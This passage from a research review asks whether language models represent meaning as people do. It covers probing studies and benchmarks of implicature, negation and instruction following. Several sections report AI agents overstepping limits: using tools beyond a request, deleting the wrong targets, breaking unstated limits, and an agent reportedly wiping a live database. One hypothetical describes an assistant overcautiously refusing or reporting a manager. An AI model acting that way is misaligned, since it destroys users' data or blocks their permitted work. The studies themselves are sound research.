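| A model with random, untrained weights | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0% |
| Guessing the most common final contents | 32.4% | 0% |

The lower rows are the controls. A probe on an untrained model did about as well as guessing that nothing had changed, so the probe was not computing the answers by itself. Training on ordinary text mattered more than training on text about beakers. T5 still reached 74.1% without the beaker training.

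The BART probe beat the guess that nothing had changed by only about 12 points, mainly because most beakers stay as they were. On the beakers that did change, where that guess is always wrong, the probe was right about 55% of the time. But 63% of its wrong answers were "empty", so some of this success may have come from a cruder rule that a beaker someone has acted on is usually empty afterwards. Errors rose with the number of instructions, from 11% after one to 33% after four.

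A linear probe can miss information too. Li and colleagues trained a much more powerful decoder to write out the contents of all the beakers from BART's representations. It got everything right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The same decoder got nothing right from an untrained model.

The second set of texts came from simple adventure games, in which a player picks up keys and opens chests. A fact could be true, false or still unknown, because the player might not have looked inside a chest yet. For 95% to 97% of objects and pairs of objects, the probe recovered every fact correctly, compared with 82% for the best simple guess. It got the entire situation right at most 54% of the time. It was nearly perfect on whether things were open or locked, but wrong about 12% of the time on directions, such as whether the kitchen was east of the bedroom.

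To find out whether the models used this information, Li and colleagues altered it. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents. In the first, someone drained the first beaker, and in the second, someone drained the second beaker. They ran the model on both texts, then replaced the first text's representation of the second beaker with the one from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the combined representation should, and a model that uses it should stop suggesting pouring from either.

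The models mostly behaved as predicted. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 38% before the swap to 75% after it. For BART, the share rose from 20% to 58%. This is good evidence for premise 3 in a very small world. It is less clear which part of the representation caused the change, because the researchers transplanted all of it, including any trace of the recent mention of draining that beaker.

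*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) used the same data but judged models by their predictions instead of by a probe, and reached less favourable results, contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding explicit statements of the beakers' contents to the training text improved both tracking and text prediction. The two papers' results are compatible if a model encodes more about a situation than it reliably uses when generating text.

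The tested versions of BART and T5 had 139 and 220 million parameters, far fewer than current models, so their error rates are of little use for predicting those of current models. Success at long practical tasks doesn't show that a model tracks situations accurately either. An assistant that moves files may do well without an accurate internal record because it can list a folder's contents. Internal tracking matters most when the assistant can't check, or can check only after it has acted, for example after it has deleted the blue folder.

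### Who did what to whom

Emptying a beaker involves only one relevant object, but many instructions involve two people or things that could easily swap roles, and the evidence there is weaker. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that kept its meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version that didn't ("the author saved the lawyer"). They used whole-sentence representations from the base models BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon.

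In all four, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was. The researchers estimated that this would hold for 77% to 91% of such sentences in Llama 2 and at least 95% in BERT. The pattern held across layers. People, by contrast, judged the passive version closer to the original. They rated it as similar to the original as a near-synonymous active sentence, "the attorney rescued the writer", and rated the reversed version no more similar than a sentence with different words, different grammar and the opposite roles.

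A few numbers in a representation could encode the roles without much affecting the overall distance, so the researchers trained a classifier to look for them. They wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The classifier had to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, for every possible pair of held-out constructions, so a shortcut such as looking for the word "by" would not help it much.

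The classifier mostly scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, when it read from the hidden units, the numbers that make up a layer's representation. It did best on a layer of GPT-2, where it averaged about 63%. Its scores there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out, so the classifier had probably not found anything general.

Attention heads, several of which carry out self-attention separately in each layer of a transformer, gave a very different result. The researchers could test them only in BERT, where words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Several of BERT's 144 heads did well. The best scored 79%, and its accuracy stayed almost the same however much the two constructions differed. In that head, the verb drew more on the giver than on the receiver in most constructions, wherever the two stood in the sentence. For comparison, about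 70% of people gave higher similarity ratings to pairs with matching roles.

BERT therefore identifies the roles, but they have little influence on its representation of the whole sentence. The two tests weren't equally hard, though. Denning and colleagues tested the heads by giving the classifier the links between words they had already picked out, such as the subject and the verb, but tested the hidden units by giving it one vector for the entire sentence. They also didn't change the heads to see whether BERT's predictions depended on them, so the result supports premise 2 more than premise 3.

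Fodor and colleagues found a similar weakness with a larger range of sentences. They collected people's similarity ratings for 2,800 pairs of sentences that systematically varied the combinations of words. Leading transformers matched these ratings poorly. A simple hybrid, which combined word vectors with a parse (a diagram of how the parts of a sentence relate to one another), matched them substantially better without any training for the task. It did better because particular changes in sentence structure affected its ratings as they affected people's. The researchers designed the pairs to be difficult, so models would probably agree more closely with people on ordinary sentences.

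Both studies compressed each sentence into a single vector, but a model doesn't have to do this when it follows an instruction. As it writes each word of its response, it can use the representation of every word in the request, including the link between "red" and "file". Poor similarity scores are therefore weak evidence that an assistant will move the wrong file. They are better evidence about systems that rely on one vector per sentence. For example, a program that searches old requests by similarity could easily return the one about the blue file when the user wants the one about the red file.

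### What happens to "not"

Negation is a case where part of a model gets the meaning right and another part overrules it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they compared the model's scores for two answers, say "frog" and "mammal". Let $\Delta(P)$ be the score for "mammal" minus the score for "frog" after prompt $P$, with $P_-$ for the prompt containing "not" and $P_+$ for the one without it. The model is right about the negated prompt if

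$$\Delta(P_-)>0$$

and it is sensitive to the negation if

$$\Delta(P_-)>\Delta(P_+)$$

Suppose "frog" leads by six points without "not" and by one point with it. The negation has moved the scores a long way in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog".

The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not", but for only 45% to 58% of those with "not", where guessing would give 50%. They were sensitive to the negation in 95% to 98% of pairs.

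The errors came largely from attention heads in the later layers, which promoted words that commonly go with "amphibian" even when "not" came before it. Zhou and colleagues disabled them by letting the heads from a certain layer onwards use only the current word and an empty marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These figures slightly overstate the gain because they are for the best starting layer in each model. Even so, removing part of the model made it better at negation, so the layers before that part must have contained a more accurate answer than the model gave. Premise 3 can evidently fail for one part of a sentence's meaning even when premise 2 holds.

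The researchers also traced how the part that handles negation correctly works in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Attention first carries "not" to the word it negates. Attention heads in the middle layers then pass on a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". They found signs of this in more than 80% of their examples. The same heads also suppressed "gas", but less strongly.

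Newer and larger models have the problem too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 105,000 examples by adding "not", "never" and similar words to existing questions, including questions about images. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly and checked whether its answers changed. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should name a city other than Madrid.

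| Model | Same answer despite the negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

When the models did change their answers, they nearly always gave another answer of the right kind, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been more confident in it.

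Yoon and colleagues found that "not" changes Gemma 3 12B's processing in three ways. Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A small set of neurons then promotes a particular candidate, such as "Paris". These neurons promote much the same candidate whatever the original answer was, so the model is especially likely to fail when that candidate is the answer it should avoid.

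Interventions confirmed that these changes affect the answer. Subtracting the average effect of "not" from the representation at the end of the prompt restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons altered the answer in about 41% of the failures.

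The researchers then trained the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident of the original answer. On the five sets of questions left out of this training, the rate of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%, while scores on general tests barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised the rate as much, but largely by teaching the model a few stock alternatives. The variety of the fine-tuned model's answers to its training questions fell from 91% to 8%, and counting only changed answers would not have shown this drop.

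Yoon and colleagues contrast the model's mechanism with people's, citing psychological research in which people first recall the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience research that favours a different account, in which the brain builds a representation of the negated phrase, much as their models did. So it is unclear how much models differ from people here. Differences between the prompts may explain part of the studies' disagreement, since "not a gas" leaves two obvious possibilities, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands, with no reason to prefer any of them.

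Hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" might be treating the "not" as a mistake. In "Move the files, but not the red one", the negation has an obvious purpose, so I expect models to miss it far less often.

 

The link with confidence is more worrying, because it suggests that models are most likely to miss a "not" when it goes against a strong habit, as in "Reply to this email, but don't sign it."

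### When the words mean something else

The instruction "Cut her some slack" means to be lenient with her. Knowing the roles and the words doesn't help with an idiom like this, because its meaning isn't built from its parts. Bollepally and colleagues had people and models rate plain sentences as well as idioms, sarcasm, jokes and slang. The table gives both of their measures of agreement, one based on average ratings and the other on distances between sentences.

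| Model | Average ratings | Distances between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

These are the overall correlations with people under the more detailed of two prompts. Every model's average ratings matched people's more closely than its distances did. Under the plainer prompt, Llama's results showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for distances. Agreement was generally higher for plain and emotional sentences than for idioms, jokes and slang.

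Some of the gap is expected, because averaging over 20 sentences smooths out odd judgments of single sentences, while distances between sentences retain them. It is also unclear how closely people agree with one another on distances, because the paper reports 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. If the lower figures are right, GPT-4 is fairly close to human agreement.

The distances come from the models' ratings, not their activations, so they can't show how a model represents an idiom internally. Larger models were not consistently better. Agreement on the distances rose from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang and from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm between Gemma 3 27B and the newer Gemma 4 31B, but it fell from 0.70 to 0.31 for emotional sentences across the Gemma models.

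### What readers add to a sentence

People also seem to represent things that a sentence leaves out. Someone who reads "I had a pancake" may well think of maple syrup. In *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such unstated details in brain scans of people reading. Their main data came from five people who read 627 sentences in short passages on topics such as beekeeping.

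The researchers fed each sentence to a language model, took its embedding, and fitted a regression that predicted activity in the brain's language areas. If $Y$ holds the brain responses and $E$ the embeddings, the regression finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y-EW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the weights small so that the regression doesn't fit noise. They then replaced each sentence with paraphrases written by Google's Gemini, up to 70 of them, and averaged the embeddings. Some paraphrases only reworded the sentence. Others added details that a reader would probably take for granted, such as the syrup.

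A few plain paraphrases did worse than the original sentence, but a larger number did as well and sometimes better, so averaging helps even when it adds no new content. Even a few enriched paraphrases did substantially better than the original, and adding more kept improving the results. Adding the original sentence's embedding back in made almost no difference with the stronger language models. The enriched paraphrases probably did better because readers' brains represent implied details as well as stated ones.

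However, the enriched paraphrases did not beat the originals on a second set of scans, in which five other people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences. Saha and colleagues point out that these sentences were short and often abstract, so Gemini's additions tended to drift from the meaning. Another possible reason is that readers of the passages had seen earlier sentences on the same topic, while the embedding covered only one sentence. The added details may have restored some of that context instead of capturing what readers inferred.

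Predicting brain activity is also a poor test of whether a model represents roles correctly. In the same study, pictures generated from only a sentence's nouns and main verbs predicted activity in the brain's language areas about as well as some language models did from those words. Full sentences added a smaller amount of predictive power. The pictures would be the same for "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" because both sentences have the same nouns and verb.

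Saha and colleagues conclude that the brain's representations are richer than those of language models. But a language model wrote the extra details, such as the syrup, so models can evidently supply them when asked. The embedding of the bare sentence seems to encode those details too weakly for a regression to use them. An assistant asked to "bring the pancakes to the table" could have the same difficulty and fail to bring plates.

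## What an instruction says and what its author means

Suppose a manager tells the assistant who looks after a company's shared drive to "clear out the old files before the audit." Deleting every file more than three years old would satisfy the literal meaning, but it would also destroy invoices and contracts that the auditors plan to examine. The company would then have to explain why it deleted them just before the audit.

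Almost any office worker would avoid this by filling in what the sentence leaves open. Commonsense interpretation has to supply at least five things.

| What the assistant has to supply | In the office |
|---|---|
| Referents, the things that the words pick out | "The old files" probably means duplicates and outdated drafts, not everything with an old date |
| Purpose | The auditors should be able to find the right records quickly |
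| Implied limits | Keep the financial records, and leave colleagues' personal folders alone |
| Priorities among conflicting wishes | Complete records matter more than a tidy drive |
| When to ask instead of guess | Ask before deleting a folder that may be the only copy |

### How listeners work out what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people infer what a speaker means from what the speaker says in a 1975 essay. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, and so is trying to be truthful, relevant and clear and to give the right amount of information. If the literal meaning alone would make the speaker uncooperative, listeners look for something else the speaker could have meant. This implied meaning is called an implicature. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan et al., 2022) gives the example of Esther, who invites Juan to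 a party on Friday and hears "I have to work". Juan hasn't literally answered, but Esther assumes that his reply is relevant, knows that people can't usually work and go to a party at the same time, and concludes that he isn't coming.

The same reasoning works for the office instruction:

1. The manager mentioned the audit, although "by Friday" would have been enough to set a deadline. The audit is therefore probably the reason for the request.
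2. Auditors examine old records, so a manager who wants the audit to go well wants those records kept.
3. The manager can expect the assistant to know this, and so had no need to add "but keep the invoices".
4. The manager therefore means that the assistant should remove the clutter and leave the records easy to find.

The third step explains why instructions leave out so many of their limits. Stating a limit that everyone takes for granted can imply something more. If the manager had written "and don't delete the accounts", the assistant might wonder whether someone had deleted accounts before.

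The conclusion is only probable, and the manager can withdraw it by adding, "I mean the paper ones in the hall cupboard. We've scanned them all." Linguists call this cancelling an implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, define both notions with probabilities. Let $G(b\mid c,u)$ be how strongly speaker and listener both take a belief $b$ to be true, in context $c$, after the remark $u$. The remark implicates $b$ if it makes $b$ more probable than its opposite:

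$$G(b\mid c,u)>G(\text{not }b\mid c,u)$$

A later remark $u'$ cancels the implicature if it makes $b$ less probable than it was:

$$G(b\mid c,u,u')<G(b\mid c,u)$$

In the office example, $b$ is the belief that the manager wants the old invoices kept. The remark about scanning lowers the probability that the manager wants the paper copies kept. An assistant that treated "keep the invoices" as a fixed rule would still leave the paper copies in the cupboard.

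An assistant can also understand a command but be unable to carry it out. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, an early study of GPT-3, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues distinguished this failure from misunderstanding the command. GPT-3 could write a song for a small child when the prompt led straight into the lyrics, but when the prompt contained "You need to write a song", it continued with encouragement to be creative and wrote no song. They considered misunderstanding the more dangerous fault, because a capable system may carry out the wrong task very well. They suggested telling the two apart by the difficulty of the examples a model fails. A model that fails even the easiest examples of a task it can otherwise do has probably misunderstood the command, while one that fails only as the examples get harder has probably reached the limit of its skill.

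To understand an instruction, the assistant needs ordinary knowledge, such as that auditors examine old invoices. It has to infer what the manager implies by mentioning the audit. It also has to notice when the instruction is underspecified, meaning that neither the words nor the context settles what to do, for example because the drive has two folders named "old". An assistant may have the knowledge and not apply it, like the chatbots that could explain the danger of refrozen fish but offered a recipe for it. It may also infer correctly that the invoices should stay, and then pick one of the two folders at random. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. The tests only examine what models answer or do, so they can't show whether human-like representations are responsible for the results.

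### Ordinary knowledge

A model could seem to know that a fox is more likely to chase a rabbit than the reverse just because the first sentence is more common in text. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a test that rules out this shortcut. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one context, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left. In the other, Ali turns right. The targets say that the piano is now to Ali's right, which fits the first context, or to Ali's left, which fits the second. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the contexts and $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the matching targets, a model passes if

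$$P(T_1\mid C_1)>P(T_1\mid C_2)\quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2\mid C_2)>P(T_2\mid C_1)$$

Each comparison uses the same target sentence twice, so it doesn't matter how common that sentence is. A model scores half a point if it gets only one of the comparisons right, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The 4,374 items cover 11 kinds of knowledge, including social relations, materials, quantities and space. The best of 20 open-weight models scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people. Models did best on social interactions, such as whether a rude person is respecting or insulting someone, where they averaged 0.86 and people scored 1.0. They did worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.96 for people. The office example depends mostly on social knowledge, while the earlier example of the burning house depends much more on spatial knowledge.

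The models' scores also depended partly on associations between words. The models tended to do better on the kinds of item where a program that only added up word embeddings did better, while people's scores didn't follow this pattern. Replacing the names and objects in an item, which shouldn't affect the answer, changed the overall scores of two small models by up to 0.07. Asking models directly which context fitted a sentence usually gave worse results than comparing probabilities, so some models' answers understated what they had learned. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test's design is still one of the cleanest available.

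Choosing between a possible and an impossible situation is easier than judging how common a possible one is. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder skill with 2,354 everyday events, each with a typical and a less typical follow-up. For example, someone who thanks their boss may mean it, or may be in tears. Three people rated how likely each follow-up was in general, and ten models from five families answered the same questions. The study used direct questions, questions with step-by-step reasoning and, for the open-weight models, a comparison of sentence probabilities, for a total of 28 configurations.

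They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4, a common threshold for moderate agreement, on both kinds of follow-up. It scored 0.43 on the typical ones and 0.51 on the others.

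These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. If people and a model each call 90% of events likely, they would agree on 82% by chance, so even 89% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.39. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had the same problem with two trained linguists, who agreed on 85% of their judgments about whether an implicature was plausible but had a kappa of 0.34. People probably rated most of the typical follow-ups likely, which would lower kappa for those follow-ups in the same way. With only three raters per event, the human answers were also noisy.

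Inconsistency is harder to explain away. Chi and colleagues later asked again about some of the same events, adding a named person and a line of conversation. Only one configuration, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for both kinds of follow-up. If an assistant's idea of what usually happens depends on the wording, it may keep the invoices when one manager asks and delete them when another does.

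### What a speaker implies

In 2022, base models were poor at implicature. Ruis and colleagues gave models 600 exchanges like the one about the party, each followed by "which means yes" or "which means no". A model was right if it gave the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were scored on written answers because their probabilities weren't available. People were right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

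| Model | Further training after text prediction | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| BlenderBot | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions, one for each dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions, one for each example | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions, one for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Models tuned on a different instruction for every example did best, and GPT-4 matched people when it reasoned step by step. The researchers concluded that this kind of tuning produced the skill much better than tuning on conversations or repeated instructions. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, because OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, which may have differed in many other ways. A model from the company Cohere, also tuned with varied instructions, scored only 60.2% without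 examples, about the same as Cohere's base model. GPT-3's gain of 11 points from five examples also suggests that it already had some of the ability and needed to be shown the task.

Later work supports that reading. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models, many of them versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. Each item had two replies to the same remark. In one item, two colleagues are asked about going to the gym. One admits to slacking off lately and the other jokes about never doing anything else on a Friday, but both mean yes. The models had to explain what each speaker intended and why someone might choose that reply. GPT-4.1 then marked the explanations out of ten against reference answers that people had checked.

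Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6. After instruction tuning and training on preferred responses, models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the final version of each model gave the better explanation 80% to 90% of the time. Some of this improvement may be in writing explanations, because a base model that understands the joke can still describe it clumsily. Even so, the base models' scores are good evidence that learning to predict text teaches models a fair amount about speakers' intentions.

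Newer models do well on some implicatures and badly on others. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested 271 of them. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on implied causes in newspaper articles and on implicatures that depend on a single word, as when "some" suggests "not all". However, models had trouble beating chance on 50 implicatures from real conversations. In one, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which implies that the family plays there. The speaker then cancels that implication by saying that the house is taking up their time.

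Living near a golf course is slim evidence of playing golf, and a model was marked wrong if it rated the implied belief less likely than not, so some of these failures may have been reasonable caution. The sample of 50 items is also small. The models' successes are weaker evidence than they appear, since in many cases the models picked the implied belief even without seeing the context or the remark, presumably because it was plausible in itself. When following an instruction, a model with the same habit would do what people usually want, regardless of what this particular person had said.

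Chi and colleagues tested an inference that depends on Grice's expectation that speakers give the right amount of information. If a friend says that Anahita thanked her boss, "and hey, guess what, she meant it", the last part seems too obvious to mention, so listeners conclude that Anahita doesn't usually mean it. People reliably drew such conclusions when the speaker added "guess what", but took the remark at face value without those words. They drew them more often when the conclusion was unflattering. When the speaker mentioned something truly unusual, people raised their estimates of how often it happens. Only 6 of the 28 model configurations reliably showed both patterns, and 4 of the 6 were larger models that reasoned step by step. Configurations that agreed more with people about which events are typical also drew more of these inferences, as expected if the inference depends on knowing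 what is typical.

Indirect requests are closer to instructions. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) pairs everyday questions with different situations and tests whether models can tell what the speaker is implying. If a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the best of five answers is that the guest wants the window closed. On 400 hard items, people were right 88% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 67% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 62% of the time.

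The researchers had chosen many of these items because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary items. They had also kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which guarantees that those five people average at least 80%. GPT-4o was right on 82% of all 819 items. Requests and offers were harder to settle than insults or rhetorical remarks, which is more worrying for instruction following. People more often disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o had assigned to requests and offers when it wrote them.

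### Reading too much into an instruction

Models can err by inferring too much as well as by being too literal. In the errors that Arai and Ren examined, models often chose a meaning stronger than the situation supported. In one item, a child has earlier asked for louder music and been ignored. The parent now asks, with a sheepish expression, whether the child could turn the volume down. People took this as a request to turn it down, but the model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

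Other errors were uncharitable. In one case, an older sibling confidently offers to carry some of a younger sibling's heavy shopping. People took this as an offer of help, but the model's interpretation was "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Prompts that told models to be charitable, or to avoid conclusions that the situation didn't support, helped small models a good deal but made little difference to larger ones.

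*MultivationBench* (2026) found a similar tendency in models interpreting stories told in words and pictures. Most of the stronger models attributed false motives to characters more often than they missed real ones. For Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio was nearly three to one. This ratio partly depends on how many wrong motives the test offers, so it doesn't measure how prone a model is to assume motives. Errors increased as the stories grew longer, apparently because the models kept relying on early clues that no longer mattered.

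Both kinds of error could do harm in the office. An uncharitable assistant might decide that a manager who wants files gone before an audit is hiding fraud, and refuse to help or report the manager. An overeager one might reason that the audit is what matters, then rename every folder and correct figures in the accounts. The second assistant has guessed the purpose correctly but wrongly treats it as permission to do anything that would serve it.

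*OverAct* (2026) measured how often agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) used tools beyond those the request needed. Having an agent restate the user's intention before acting didn't reduce the excess and sometimes slightly increased it. Having it ask a clarifying question did reduce the excess, but agents also finished fewer tasks because the test counted a question as no action. Giving the agent an exact list of permitted tools worked best, but someone has to know the right list in advance, and looser lists gave little protection. Since restating the intention didn't help, the results suggest that many agents understand the request and still do more than it calls for. For example, an assistant can correctly write "The manager wants me to remove outdated drafts" and then also empty the recycling bin.

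### Noticing that something is missing

Sometimes no amount of inference settles what the author meant. If the shared drive has a folder called "old" and another called "old 2", even the manager's closest colleague might have to ask. Suppose the assistant's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong guess would do harm $L$, and interrupting the manager costs $q$. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

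$$pL>q$$

Archiving the wrong folder does little harm, so the assistant can go ahead without asking. Permanently deleting the only copy of the accounts could do so much harm that even a 5% chance of error is reason to ask first.

The study closest to the office example found that coding agents respond to the first of these quantities and almost entirely ignore the second. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of a project or restarting a service, taken from documented incidents or the known behaviour of a tool. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The instructions ranged from naming the target in full to saying something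 like "the old one" when several things fitted. The files and tools stayed the same throughout.

The table gives results across all versions. An agent overstepped if it acted on the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its commands.

| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
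| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly always acted, so it did the right thing most often and also overstepped most often. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

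The vagueness of the target mattered most. When agents acted, 68% of their actions were correct and within bounds if the instruction named the target in full, but only 9% were if the target was at its vaguest. An agent that picks one of several equally good candidates will usually pick wrongly, so the mistake was to guess at all. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread through shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

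Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent a definite question to ask, such as which of four branches to delete. A warning that the system is in public use signals danger without pointing to a missing fact, but a person would still ask, "Are you sure?" The agents ran with the usual permission requests turned off, and several of the models were small, so these figures don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. In 2026, however, an agent working on a test system for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

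Codex 5.1 mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after describing what it would do. A model's apparent judgment about when to ask may therefore depend partly on whether its software makes asking easy.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. The researchers wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, then made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits (such as which files the agent may open) either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

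| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was unclear, which lets the user see that something is wrong. When the limits were unclear, they finished about as often as before but broke those limits along the way. A manager would find the drive tidy and might not discover the missing files until the audit.

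Not all of these failures show poor judgment. The researchers held agents to limits that the instruction no longer mentioned, and even a sensible person might not have guessed some of them. The row for ambiguous limits is a fairer test, because there the agent had some indication that a limit existed. Agents that stopped to ask also received no reply, so their runs usually counted as unfinished. To allow for this, the researchers replaced the result of each such run with the average result for the same agent and task when the instruction was complete. With $J$ for success (1 or 0), $C$ for whether the agent asked (1 or 0) and $F$ for that average, the adjusted result is

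$$J'=(1-C)\,J+C\,F$$

With this adjustment, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, so agents had often noticed that they didn't know what to do. When limits are missing, it rises only from zero to 3.2%. Agents with complete instructions succeed about 76.5% of the time, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing limits, and seldom noticed that a limit might be missing.

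How well a model followed complete instructions did not predict how well it handled incomplete ones. The two versions of GPT-5.6 did best of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when something was ambiguous or missing.

Agents can learn to judge when a question is worth asking. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 86% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. The second figure matters because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 incomplete programming tasks, found that too many questions waste the user's time without improving the result. They can also fill the agent's context with irrelevant details. Users can't answer some questions. The manager probably knows whether last year's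 contracts must stay, but not which file format takes up the most space.

Most of these experiments use a second model in place of the user, so it is hard to say how much asking questions would help real people. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), answers from a simulated user sometimes greatly improved a model's guesses about the user's goals. But the simulated user also repeated questions back or mixed false information into correct answers. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which coding agents question a client before writing software, deals with this by having another model check every reply before the agent sees it. Real managers' replies are not checked this way, and may be as vague as "the usual ones" when the assistant asks which files they mean.

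An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response to a vague request from asking for clarification and from failing to notice the problem. It works well for a written report, because a reader who sees a wrong assumption can ask for another version. For the shared drive, it works only if the assistant also chooses an action that the manager can undo. It could move the "old" folder to an archive, leave "old 2" where it is, and tell the manager what it did.

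## Whether human-like representations make instructions easier to follow

Premise 4, that human-like structure makes commonsense interpretation easier, has the least direct evidence of the five premises. It is also easy to confuse evidence for this premise with evidence for something else, because at least three claims sound alike.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models with more human-like structure also follow instructions better | Scores on both, for many models |
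| Human-like structure lets a model learn to follow instructions from fewer examples | Base models that differ in structure and little else, tuned on the same examples |
| Instruction tuning makes a model's structure more human-like | The same model before and after tuning, on a measure that doesn't itself require following instructions |

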